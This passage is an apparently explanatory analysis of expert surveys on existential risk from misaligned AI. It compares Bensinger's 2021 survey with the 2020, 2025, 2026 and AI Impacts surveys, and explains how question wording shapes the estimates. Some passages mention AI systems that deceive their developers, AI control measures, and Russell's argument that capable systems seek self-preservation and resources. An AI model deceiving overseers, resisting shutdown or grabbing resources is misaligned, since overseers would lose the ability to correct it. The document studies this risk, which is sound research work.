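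The other three had more specific reasons. The MIRI researcher who answered (0.98, 0.96) saw a remote chance that people would deliberately salvage a small amount of value, orders of magnitude less than full alignment would have achieved. In that case the AI does what its deployers intended, so the answer to the misalignment question is no, but the future is still drastically worse than it would have been after more research. The remaining two (0.68, 0.63 and 0.8, 0.7) commented only on the wording. None of the five gave a first answer more than ten percentage points above their second.

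Nine people gave the same answer to both questions. A strategy researcher who answered (0.1, 0.1) admitted to not thinking too hard about the difference between the questions, and others may have done the same without saying so. An FHI respondent who answered (0.5, 0.5) described a future in which cheap AI systems that think like humans speed up science enormously. The dangers they listed were that individuals might do harm with powerful AI early on, and that a perfected "happiness drug" might leave humanity content to live as monks. Neither is misalignment in Bensinger's sense, so both of this person's answers may be closer to a general estimate of the risk from AI.

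### The 2017 prediction

Bensinger tested his prediction that at least 80% would answer above 10% on the nineteen respondents who named one of the five organisations it covered and had done a lot of technical or strategy research. Eleven of them (58%) answered above 10% to the insufficient-research question, as did ten of the fifteen (67%) who did technical safety research. He considered 58% far below his prediction, and thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 but also cast some doubt on the original claim.

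The result depends heavily on the word "more" in Bensinger's prediction. Five of the nineteen respondents answered exactly 10%, a natural round number for someone who thinks the risk is real but not large. If he had predicted answers of at least 10%, he would have been right, since sixteen of the nineteen (84%) gave such answers.

The result also depends on the choice of question. The misalignment question, like the 2017 claim, includes failure to solve an impossible problem. Fifteen of the nineteen (79%) gave an answer above 10% on that question, as did twelve of the fifteen technical researchers (80%). But it doesn't match the claim exactly either, because it also includes disasters in which researchers had solved everything and nobody used the solution. The 2017 claim probably falls somewhere between the two questions, and so would the score for his prediction.

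These corrections support the prediction as worded more than the view behind it. In the forum argument, Bensinger had said he expected a lot of the field to give much more than 10%. Of the fourteen people in his test from outside MIRI, only two answered above 25% on insufficient research, and eight answered 10% or less. If the other researchers outside MIRI resembled these fourteen, his impression of the field was too pessimistic in 2021, whether or not it had been in 2017.

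He also complained more broadly that public estimates were lower than specialists' own, and the survey supports him better on this point. Of the 43 respondents, 34 put the risk from misalignment above 10%, the top of the range 80,000 Hours had published. The comparison is rough, because that range covered only a century but included catastrophes from causes other than misalignment.

### How far to trust the numbers

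Bensinger advised caution in drawing strong conclusions, partly because people's views may have affected whether they replied. If the roughly 73 people who did not reply would have averaged 10% on insufficient research, the mean for the whole group would be about 18% instead of 30%. If they would have averaged 50%, it would be over 42%. The data don't rule out either figure. Bensinger found that people who received the survey early, in the middle or late replied at nearly the same rates, between 28% and 30% counting only those who named an affiliation. This suggests that the short deadline for late recipients did not matter much, but it doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

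Many respondents would have known that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. He suggested that some might have given higher answers to please him, and that the forum discussion might have anchored those who had followed it. He also checked whether his colleagues had replied more readily than others. MIRI staff were 17 of the 117 recipients, about 15%, and five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation, about 19%. This small difference could be due to chance. The other twelve MIRI recipients may also have replied without naming an affiliation, so MIRI's true share of all 44 respondents could be anywhere from 11% to 39%.

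Earlier estimates give some reason to think that the sample leaned towards pessimism. A reader who keeps a database of such estimates commented on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* that this survey's numbers were about the fourth highest of around fifteen. This was surprising because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. One possible explanation is that people give lower numbers in public, where a high one might make them look like cranks. Another commenter had noticed their own estimates drifting downwards in conversations with people whom a high number might put off. The database's keeper replied that, if this were the explanation, anonymous surveys should generally produce high numbers, but three earlier ones, including one of safety and governance researchers in 2020, had all produced lower averages. The keeper suspected that something was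 distinctive about Bensinger's survey but could not say what.

The answers were often hasty. The CHAI respondent who answered (0.1, 0.15) had spent about three minutes on the question, though many days on related ones. The Open Philanthropy researcher who answered (0.2, 0.5) had barely thought about the probabilities, and an FHI technical researcher who answered (0.2, 0.4) said that people shouldn't take the numbers seriously. One respondent hadn't worked on AI for about four years. Another, who answered (0.68, 0.63), warned that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the numbers by tens of percentage points.

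Some respondents had firmer numbers. An OpenAI researcher who answered (0.1, 0.3) mostly matched the questions to ones they had been pondering for years, and their numbers had changed little in about two years. The researcher who gave the lowest pair, (0.019, 0.02), took these probabilities quite seriously. Ordinary instability also affects the averages less than individual answers, since some people would move up and others down. It is a bigger problem for the ratios, because someone who might answer either question with 0.1 today and 0.15 tomorrow could produce a ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5 without changing their view.

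The person who gave ranges had a deeper objection, which was that their probabilities were so unstable that answering felt somehow pathological. They preferred to say only that AI risk was one of the most valuable problems in the world to work on. They thought assigning probabilities was useful for choosing a cause but unhelpful for people who take direct responsibility for solving the problem. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a 2023 post that cites Bensinger's survey, likewise doubted that a person who gives a probability when asked has the outcome in mind in any stable way.

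Some respondents may also have adjusted their numbers because they knew that informed people disagreed with them, while others may have given the number their own reasoning led to. One reader, surprised by the wide spread, suggested asking for both numbers and predicted that the adjusted ones would be closer together. If most people gave unadjusted numbers, the range from 2% to 98% exaggerates how differently they would act.

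Bensinger, who collected the comments, noticed that people who gave high probabilities left more substantive ones. The reasons given for the gap therefore come disproportionately from the more worried respondents, and someone who answered (0.05, 0.1) might have explained it quite differently.

One reader, who drafted a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked people not to cite the survey as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom. That seems right for the averages. The direction of the gap between the two answers is more reliable, because many of the biases that might inflate one answer would also inflate the other, and because 29 people gave insufficient research the lower probability and only five gave it the higher one. The size of the gap is much less certain, and there is no later round to check it against, since Bensinger described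 the survey as a one-off.

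## Surveys that compare futures with less or more safety effort

Three other groups have asked people to estimate the risk from AI under a stated assumption about efforts to reduce it. Their surveys took place in August 2020 (nine months before Bensinger's), late 2025 and March 2026. None of them uses the same comparison world as Bensinger's, so their estimates measure something different from his, even where the wording looks similar.

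### Halting the effort, enlarging it and leaving companies alone

Two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 45% if all safety research stopped tomorrow. Ana puts it at 35% given the amount of research she expects, and at 15% if humanity made the two-million-researcher-year effort in Bensinger's example. Ben thinks the expected research will discover nearly everything worth discovering, so he gives 20% for the expected amount and 18% for the larger effort.

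Ben thinks the expected research lowers the risk by 25 points, while Ana thinks it lowers the risk by only 10. Yet Ana would answer about 20% to Bensinger's question, and Ben would answer about 2%. Someone can therefore believe that present work is very valuable and that a vast expansion would add little, or the reverse. A question about a halt measures the value of present work, and a question about a huge effort measures the value of the expansion.

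Asking what happens if nobody intervenes is also different from asking what happens with less safety research. Intervention usually means that a government or another outsider restricts AI companies, and an unrestricted company might do a great deal of safety research or none.

The surveys also differ in what they asked respondents to estimate. Bensinger asked for the difference between two worlds as a single number. The 2020 survey and the 2025 study asked for the risk in each of two worlds, so readers can calculate the difference themselves. The 2026 survey asked about only one world, so its answers can't be used to calculate a difference.

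### The 2020 survey and its world without longtermist work

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 safety and governance researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, Open Philanthropy and other organisations, and 75 (56%) replied. They mainly wanted to find out which routes to catastrophe researchers considered most likely. They also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, defined as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

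Their published summary leaves out the totals. One of the organisers gave them in a comment on Bensinger's results.

| Question in the 2020 survey | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 23% | 10% |
| The same, within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| The same, if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality do no further work on AI safety and governance | 32% | 25% |

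Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. "Rationality" here refers to a community that overlaps with effective altruism and has discussed AI risk since the 2000s. Astral Codex Ten reported roughly the same medians from the unpublished full paper, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%.

The means imply that the future work of these communities lowers the probability of catastrophe by nine points, from 32% to 23%, which is a little over a quarter of the risk. The medians imply a reduction of 15 points, or 60% of the risk. The means are safer to rely on because, if the same people answered both questions, the difference between the means equals the average reduction those people expected. The difference between the medians may not match any one person's answers. The organisers didn't publish individual answers, so readers can't tell whether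 most people expected a reduction of about nine points or a few expected forty and the rest almost none.

The nine-point difference does not measure the value of technical safety research, because the question also removes governance work. It also removes only the work of three communities, so academics and company engineers outside them continue theirs. Astral Codex Ten described the 25% as the risk if "we don't make a directed effort to prevent it", which is a much more drastic condition than the one respondents were given.

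Respondents also had to guess whether anyone else would take over the work. They were asked to assume no other important changes, for example in beliefs about how important or tractable AI risk is, so they couldn't suppose that the communities quit because AI turned out to be safe. But the question left open whether a university or an AI company would hire replacements. Someone who expects replacements should see little extra risk, even if they think the work is essential. Many respondents worked at organisations with close ties to effective altruism, so they were partly estimating the value of their own careers, which may have inflated the extra risk they reported.

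This survey can't be combined with Bensinger's to estimate the risk at three levels of effort, because the two groups of respondents evidently had very different views of the total risk. The mean risk in this survey was 32% without the three communities' work and 23% with it. Bensinger's respondents thought on average that a huge technical effort would avert 30 percentage points of risk, and subtracting that from 23% gives minus 7%.

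### Why the 2020 total was lower than the 2021 answer on misalignment

The 2020 total for all AI catastrophes had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. The 2021 answers on misalignment alone were higher, with a mean of 40% and a median of 30%, even though a total that includes misalignment should be the larger figure.

These numbers understate the real discrepancy. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI systems, and the other two involved war and deliberate misuse. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%. Half of 23% is about 12%, so the 2021 figure for misalignment is more than three times as high. This calculation is rough because it multiplies a mean by a median and because some of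 the "other" scenarios may also involve misalignment.

Differences in definition, taken literally, make the puzzle worse, because the 2020 definition is wider and should have produced a higher total. It covers catastrophes in which AI was only a significant risk factor, as well as futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* complained that the question therefore combined the risk of too much AI use with the risk of too little. One of the organisers agreed and defended the combination, but said the instructions should have made it clear.

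However, the organiser who supplied the totals suspected that some respondents had overlooked the definition and read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, since people often skip clarifications. The organiser also thought that Bensinger's phrase, a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, sounds more probable even though it means much the same. Either would explain a lower number in 2020, but nobody has tested them by giving the two wordings to similar groups.

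Bensinger pointed to the answer format. His 2021 survey let respondents give any probability, while the 2020 survey offered a list from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the 33 options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%. A respondent could easily take this as a sign that low answers were normal. The middle option was 20%, so even someone who picked the centre for lack of a better idea would have given an answer below the 2021 mean. Bensinger doubted that listing the low options first made much difference. The crowding below 10% is a more plausible influence, given how strongly formats affect estimates of small probabilities, but again no one tested both formats on the same people.

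The samples are easier to check, because the 2021 answers are available by organisation. Five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in 2021 worked at MIRI (19%), compared with one of 43 in 2020 (2%). The five MIRI respondents' answers on misalignment averaged 80%. If they counted for only 2% of the 2021 sample, its mean would fall from 40% to about 36%, which would narrow the 17-point gap between the surveys by about four points.

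The true effect could be bigger, because some of the seventeen people who named no organisation may also have worked at MIRI. Bensinger calculates that leaving out both these seventeen and the MIRI staff gives a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. This closes most of the gap between the means but little of the gap between the medians, since 26% is still far above 10%. It probably removes too many people, as there is no reason to think that all seventeen were from MIRI.

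Bensinger's survey also went to OpenAI and DeepMind, which the 2020 organisers did not list among the organisations they surveyed. This can't explain why his numbers were higher, because OpenAI's six respondents gave misalignment a mean of 21%, well below the rest of the sample, and no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. The 2020 survey went to several smaller groups and to organisations with broader concerns than advanced AI, and it was aimed at people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk. This choice of recipients may explain some of the difference, but there is no way to tell how much without a breakdown of the 2020 answers.

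Chance also accounts for some of the 17-point gap, but not all of it. With answers as spread out as those in 2021, the mean of 43 people's answers would typically be off by four or five points because of who happened to reply.

MIRI's larger share is therefore the only explanation with direct evidence, and it explains part of the difference in means but very little of the difference in medians. The answer list, the sound of the wording, and respondents' knowledge that Bensinger himself considered the risk high are plausible causes of the rest. One 2020 respondent recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to rate at 10%. They gave the number anyway, but others with similar views may have hesitated, and may have found it easier to be frank with a MIRI researcher.

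### Business as usual and cost-effective mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts about the same risks with and without extra precautions. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

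The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, and estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each of these, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

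| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Cost-effective mitigations roughly halved each of these probabilities. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five did, though none fell below 5%.

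The threshold for catastrophe in this table is far lower than Bensinger's. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to rights, democracy or privacy. A conventional world war, which Bostrom used as an example of a disaster humanity could recover from, would easily meet this threshold. The experts gave environmental harm from AI a 12% chance of meeting it even with mitigations, a higher chance than they gave misalignment.

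Some outcomes on the list, such as a permanent global dictatorship, might well be existential, but the answers don't show which outcome an expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The 17% for misalignment and Bensinger's 40% therefore estimate different quantities, even though both concern AI systems acting against human intentions.

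The mitigations are also much broader than technical research. One expert on misalignment mentioned methods for detecting AI systems that deceive their developers, and AI control, which means preventing a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. But that expert attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress and to rules requiring companies to adopt basic internal security. Another expert, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power, mandatory testing before release and incident reporting. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario's description short because a figure such as a share of national income might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policy packages.

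Business as usual includes some safety research, because a company that already has a safety team would keep it. The study therefore compares the present level of effort with a moderately higher one, and much of the extra effort is not research. The 9% left over for misalignment is what the experts expected to remain after an affordable set of precautions. A much larger effort might remove most of it, so it is not the remaining risk in the sense of the 2021 survey.

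The study has one advantage over a comparison between surveys because the same experts rated both scenarios. But anyone who has just rated "business as usual" will expect to give a lower number for "mitigations". Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Such similar reductions for problems as different as toxic content and rogue AI suggest that some experts applied a general discount instead of thinking about what would work against each one.

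The probability of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, mitigations may already have been under way, or the high probabilities may have had more room to fall. Their survey design can't distinguish between these reasons, and they did not ask which mitigations would be effective.

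### Companies that proceed "largely unimpeded"

Unlike the others, the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares asked about only one scenario. They adapted an AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment, adding a parenthesis that told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They ran the survey at a public event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares, the president of MIRI, co-wrote. Soares gave a short talk, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

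The mean estimate was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The parenthesis cannot have caused the shift, because the wording was identical both times. However, people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

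The condition is useful because it removes disagreement about whether governments will step in. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 60% likely if governments leave AI companies alone and 20% likely if they step in, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 44%. A friend who agrees with her about the technology but thinks governments will almost certainly do nothing would say nearly 60%. With the parenthesis, both would say 60%, which shows that they agree about the technology.

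The condition can't show how much intervention would help, because that also requires the 20%, which Kestin and Soares didn't ask for. The survey also can't confirm their suspicion that the parenthesis raised the estimates, because it differed in other ways from the one that put the original question to AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Giving half the audience the question without the parenthesis would have isolated its effect.

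The condition also does not specify how much safety research is done. A respondent who expects companies to solve the problem unaided should give a low answer, while one who expects them to race ahead carelessly should give a high one. Neither answer shows how much the respondent thinks further research could achieve.

### The comparison worlds side by side

| Question | Worlds involved | What differs between them | Technical research alone? |
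|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, insufficient research | Our future, and one with a huge civilisational effort on technical safety | The amount of good technical research | Yes, as worded |
| 2021, misalignment | Our future, with no comparison world specified | Nothing specified | No |
| 2020, no further work by three communities | Our future, and one without their later work | Safety and governance work by those communities | No |
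| 2025 Delphi study | Present practices, and cost-effective mitigation | An unspecified mix of research, company practice and regulation | No |
| 2026 Harvard survey | One in which outsiders barely restrict AI companies | Nothing, since there is only one world | No |

Only Bensinger's insufficient-research question varies technical research alone, and even there some respondents let governance change too. The 2020 and 2025 answers can still set a rough upper limit on how much technical research reduces the risk. If the three communities' governance work does not increase the risk, then halting only their technical research could not do more harm than halting both, so the research's average estimated effect is at most the nine points implied by the 2020 means. By the same reasoning, the research in the Delphi experts' imagined packages lowers the probability of catastrophe from misalignment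 by at most eight points. Neither limit applies to an effort on the scale Bensinger described, which respondents in 2020 and 2025 were not asked to imagine.

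## AI Impacts questions on extinction from loss of human control

Bensinger's misalignment question was about one cause of catastrophe. Since 2022, AI Impacts has asked much larger groups of researchers a similar question about humans being unable to control AI, along with a question about AI catastrophe from any cause. The estimates were higher for the single cause, even though catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than catastrophe from any cause. The reason for this discrepancy also matters for Bensinger's results.

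### Three wordings for three random groups

In the first round, in 2016, AI Impacts asked about extinction only indirectly. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5%. Respondents might have had lesser disasters in mind, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included two questions that were more direct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which included a third.

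All three direct questions ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause or the deadline.

- In the general question, the cause is "future AI advances".
- In the loss-of-control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- In the time-limited question, the cause is again "future AI advances", but the outcome has to come about "within the next 100 years".

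The survey software assigned the questions at random, and each respondent saw at most one of the three. In 2023 about half of those who answered received the general question, and a quarter received each of the other two.

| Question | Year | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
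| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Time-limited | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of individual answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, answers to the general question had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, with the median up from 5% a year earlier. The doubling of the median overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents moves. In 2023, at least 41% of respondents answered 10% or more to the general question. In 2024, 51% did so across the three wordings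 combined.

Portfolio gives no separate 2024 result for the loss-of-control question, but it reports a mean of 18.2% for all 1,489 answers to the three wordings. If AI Impacts divided respondents among the wordings in the same proportions as in 2023, the loss-of-control and time-limited questions together must have averaged about 18.1%. That average is consistent with means of 21% for loss of control and 15% for the time-limited question, which would continue the earlier pattern, but also with 18% for both.

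### A part that came out larger than the whole

The general question about catastrophe from AI advances covers catastrophes from human inability to control advanced AI and also from misuse of AI that people fully control. Answers to the loss-of-control question should therefore have been lower, or equal if respondents thought loss of control was the only route to catastrophe. In both years, however, its mean was three to five points higher than the general question's, and its median was twice as high.

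The real discrepancy is probably larger. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median respondent assigned about half of the probability of AI catastrophe to scenarios with misaligned systems. If the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey agreed, their mean for loss of control should have been about 8%, half of the general figure, instead of 19.4%. This comparison is rough because Clarke's respondents were specialists and loss of control is not quite the same as misalignment.

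When AI Impacts published the 2022 results, it suggested two explanations. One was noise, since different people had answered the two questions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a typical picture. For example, people told about a politically active young woman often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

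### Could it be chance?

In 2022, it was reasonable to guess that the gap between the two groups' means was noise. With about 150 people per group and answers this spread out, chance differences in group membership would typically shift the gap by 2.7 points. The observed gap was 4.8 points, and two groups with identical views would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve.

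The 2023 groups were several times larger, which cut the typical error to 1.2 points. The gap shrank to 3.2 points, but groups with identical views would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Chance is an even less likely explanation if the true answer for loss of control is lower, as it logically must be.

The more worried respondents also gave noticeably higher numbers when the question named loss of control, so the higher median was not just a result of rounding. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 points for the general question and 29 points for loss of control. The general median was 5%, so the bottom of the middle half lay between 0% and 5% and the top between 19% and 24%. By the same reasoning, the top for loss of control lay between 29% and 39%.

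### Could respondents have read the questions differently?

Some respondents may have read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans cannot control advanced AI. Someone who sees a 10% chance that humans lose control, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, should answer 5% but would answer 50% on this reading. If the mistake added 40 points to each affected answer, only 8% of respondents would need to make it to raise the mean by 3.2 points and produce the gap. But if the correct mean were about 8%, as the 2020 answers suggest, more than a quarter of respondents would have to make it, which is harder to believe.

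Another possible reading is that being permanently unable to control the most powerful systems on Earth is itself "disempowerment", whether or not anything else goes wrong. A respondent who reads the word this way would be estimating little more than how likely humans are to lose control at all. The general question doesn't draw attention to that kind of future, so the same person might think mainly of extinction when answering it.

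"Advanced AI systems" may also suggest something more powerful than "AI advances" does. A researcher could take "AI advances" to include the next few versions of today's products, which seem unlikely to kill everyone. Read literally, both questions cover the whole future, but the kind of AI a respondent imagines could still affect their probability estimate.

AI Impacts could test these readings by asking some respondents to explain their answers in a sentence, as Bensinger's comment box let his respondents do.

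### Support theory

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its "support". The judged probability is the support for the description divided by the total support for it and for its alternative:

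judged probability = support for / (support for + support against)

A vague description tends to bring less to mind than a specific one. For example, people asked about death from natural causes do not think of heart disease, cancer and every other illness. When separate groups estimate the probability of each specific cause, their estimates typically add up to more than another group's estimate for "natural causes" as a whole.

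The same thing could happen with AI. In the invented figures below, people who all know the same facts answer different questions about AI catastrophe. The support against stays at 95 throughout to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What the question describes | Support for | Support against | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI, no cause named | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Catastrophe because humans cannot control AI | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
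| Catastrophe because people misuse AI | 4 | 95 | 4% |
| Catastrophe from AI by any other route | 3 | 95 | 3% |

The probabilities for the three routes add up to between 16% and 17%, more than three times the 5% for the whole, and the probability for loss of control alone is nearly twice that for the whole. The theory generally predicts the first result. It permits but does not require the second, which is a stronger effect. The second result happens here because the words "humans cannot control AI" bring to mind a story that "AI" alone did not. If one question listed all three routes, the support could reach 17, and the judged probability about 15%.

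The time-limited question fits this account. It too describes part of what the general question covers, but its mean was 1.8 points lower, as it should be, though a difference that small could be chance. A deadline only narrows the event, whereas a cause also gives the respondent a reason to expect it.

Most of the people AI Impacts surveys have given such questions limited thought, so for many of them the wording may well have supplied the idea of loss of control. Naming it should have added little for researchers who already had it in mind, and there is some evidence that it is the standard picture of the danger. When Kauk had large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, choose the main cause of an AI catastrophe from four options, 88% of their answers were loss of control, and Kauk thinks the models largely reflect what people have written.

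Misreading and support theory probably both contributed, and the published averages are not enough to determine how much each did. Support theory also doesn't establish which number is closer to the truth. Someone who answers 5% to the general question may have forgotten some ways that things could go wrong, in which case the lower figure is the mistake.

### Other surveys that name a cause

People may therefore give a cause a higher probability when a survey asks about it alone than when they divide a total among several causes. Bensinger's survey named a cause in both questions and never asked for the total risk from AI, which may partly explain why its mean for misalignment was 17 points above the 2020 survey's mean of 23% for all AI catastrophes. In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean for loss of control was 1.2 to 1.3 times the general mean. Applying that ratio to the 23% gives 28% to 30%,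 so naming the cause might explain five to seven of the 17 points. Specialists who have thought about misalignment for years may be less sensitive to wording than ordinary AI researchers, which would make the effect smaller.

The effect could be larger in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose experts rated 24 risks one at a time. If the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but an expert who had estimated the total first might have given a very different figure.

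### One person answering both questions

Respondents who answer both a general and a specific question can notice a contradiction, since few people would write 5% for catastrophe from AI and then 10% for catastrophe from loss of control directly below it. But how they fix it may depend on the order of the questions. Someone who has already written 5% for the general question may lower the second answer to 5%, while someone who first wrote 10% for the specific question may raise the general answer to 12%. Such a survey should therefore randomize the order.

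The AI Impacts data suggest that respondents don't always notice when their answers conflict. Nearly everyone who answered one of the three direct questions in 2023 also divided 100% among five kinds of impact. The worst kind covered any extremely bad outcome and assumed that the powerful machines would exist, so its probability should have been at least about as high as the answer to the general question. Both medians were 5%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that most "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or something similar. But the mean for that option was only 9%, against 16.2% for the general question. Some respondents may regard permanent disempowerment as less than extremely bad. Another possible reason, from support theory, is that the list of five spelled out the good and neutral futures and so gave those alternatives more support.

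Neither of the two causes in Bensinger's survey contains the other, so respondents had no contradiction to notice. Naming a cause may have raised both answers, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than either number. The comparison may still be slightly off, because the misalignment question had one short phrase about deployers' intentions, while Note B to the insufficient-research question described a comparison world in detail. If detail raises answers, it probably raised those to the insufficient-research question more, and the true gap between the two risks is wider than the answers suggest.

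A safer method is to ask for the total and then for its parts. Kauk used a version of this, putting the general question word for word to 241 language models and having each name the most likely cause. But Kauk sent everything in one message, so the models could see the four causes and their examples when they gave the total. The median total was 10%. Naming the most likely cause also doesn't measure its share, since a model that gave loss of control 40% and each of the other causes 20% would make the same choice as one that gave it 97%. Clarke and colleagues came closer by having people divide 100% among scenarios, although naming some scenarios may have raised their shares and lowered the share of "other".

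### Why loss of control is not an omission

The loss-of-control question describes a mechanism and does not mention safety research, so even a perfectly accurate answer would not show how much further research could reduce the risk. People could be unable to control AI because they did too little research, researched the wrong things, or faced an impossible task. "Inability" fits the last of these at least as well as the first, though it may suggest that people failed to do something.

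It is also unclear whether the question covers people who could keep control but choose to give it up. Kauk's list of causes separates competitive pressure that leads companies or armies to "cede control to AIs" from rogue AI. A respondent who drew the same line would not count those cases as "inability", while another might. Technical research may do little to stop a company from handing over decisions because its rivals have, so the two respondents would include risks that research affects to quite different degrees.

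## Survey questions on whether safety research deserves more effort

The loss-of-control question leaves out safety research, but other questions in the AI Impacts survey are directly about it. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers whether society should give safety research more priority, and whether a well-known argument for worrying about advanced AI describes a problem worth working on. Respondents choose from verbal options such as "more" or "much harder", so their answers show how opinion has shifted but don't give probabilities.

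### Who took part in the four rounds

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2022 it invited only a random half of them, because it had split the pool with a team running another survey. For 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and invited every author whose address it could find.

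| Round | Venues | Replies | Response rate | Answers to the priority question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two | Roughly 350 | Somewhat above 15% | 167 |
| 2022 | Two | 738 | 17% | 263 |
| 2023 | Six | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 |

The 2016 total is an estimate. That year 259 people answered one version of a question about when machines will outperform humans, and 97 answered the other. AI Impacts says only that the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses because emails to them bounced or failed.

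The December 2024 round was probably smaller. Its direct question on extinction was answered by 1,489 people, and if they were about 95% of all respondents, as in 2023, the total was a little under 1,600.

Adding venues could have changed the results even if nobody changed their mind. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with the full sample, and found very similar opinions. Their detailed figures cover forecasts of AI milestones, such as when a machine could win a mathematics competition, so the check is less direct for the questions about safety.

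### Is Russell's problem important, hard and worth working on now?

Three of the questions start from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell worries about machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. He argues that the goals people give such a machine may not match human values, which are very hard to define precisely, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it do its task.

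Russell also gives a mathematical reason why a small mismatch between a system's objective and what people want can matter a lot. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. A system that runs a chemical plant, for example, might control temperature, pressure and the amount of waste released into a river. If its objective counts only output, and releasing more waste raises output even slightly, it will release as much as it can. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

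After reading the argument, respondents said whether it points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem is compared with those others. AI Impacts published every answer for 2022. For 2023, Grace and colleagues give some percentages in the text and the rest only in a chart.

| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
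|---|---|---|---|
| Important? | Not a real problem | 4% | – |
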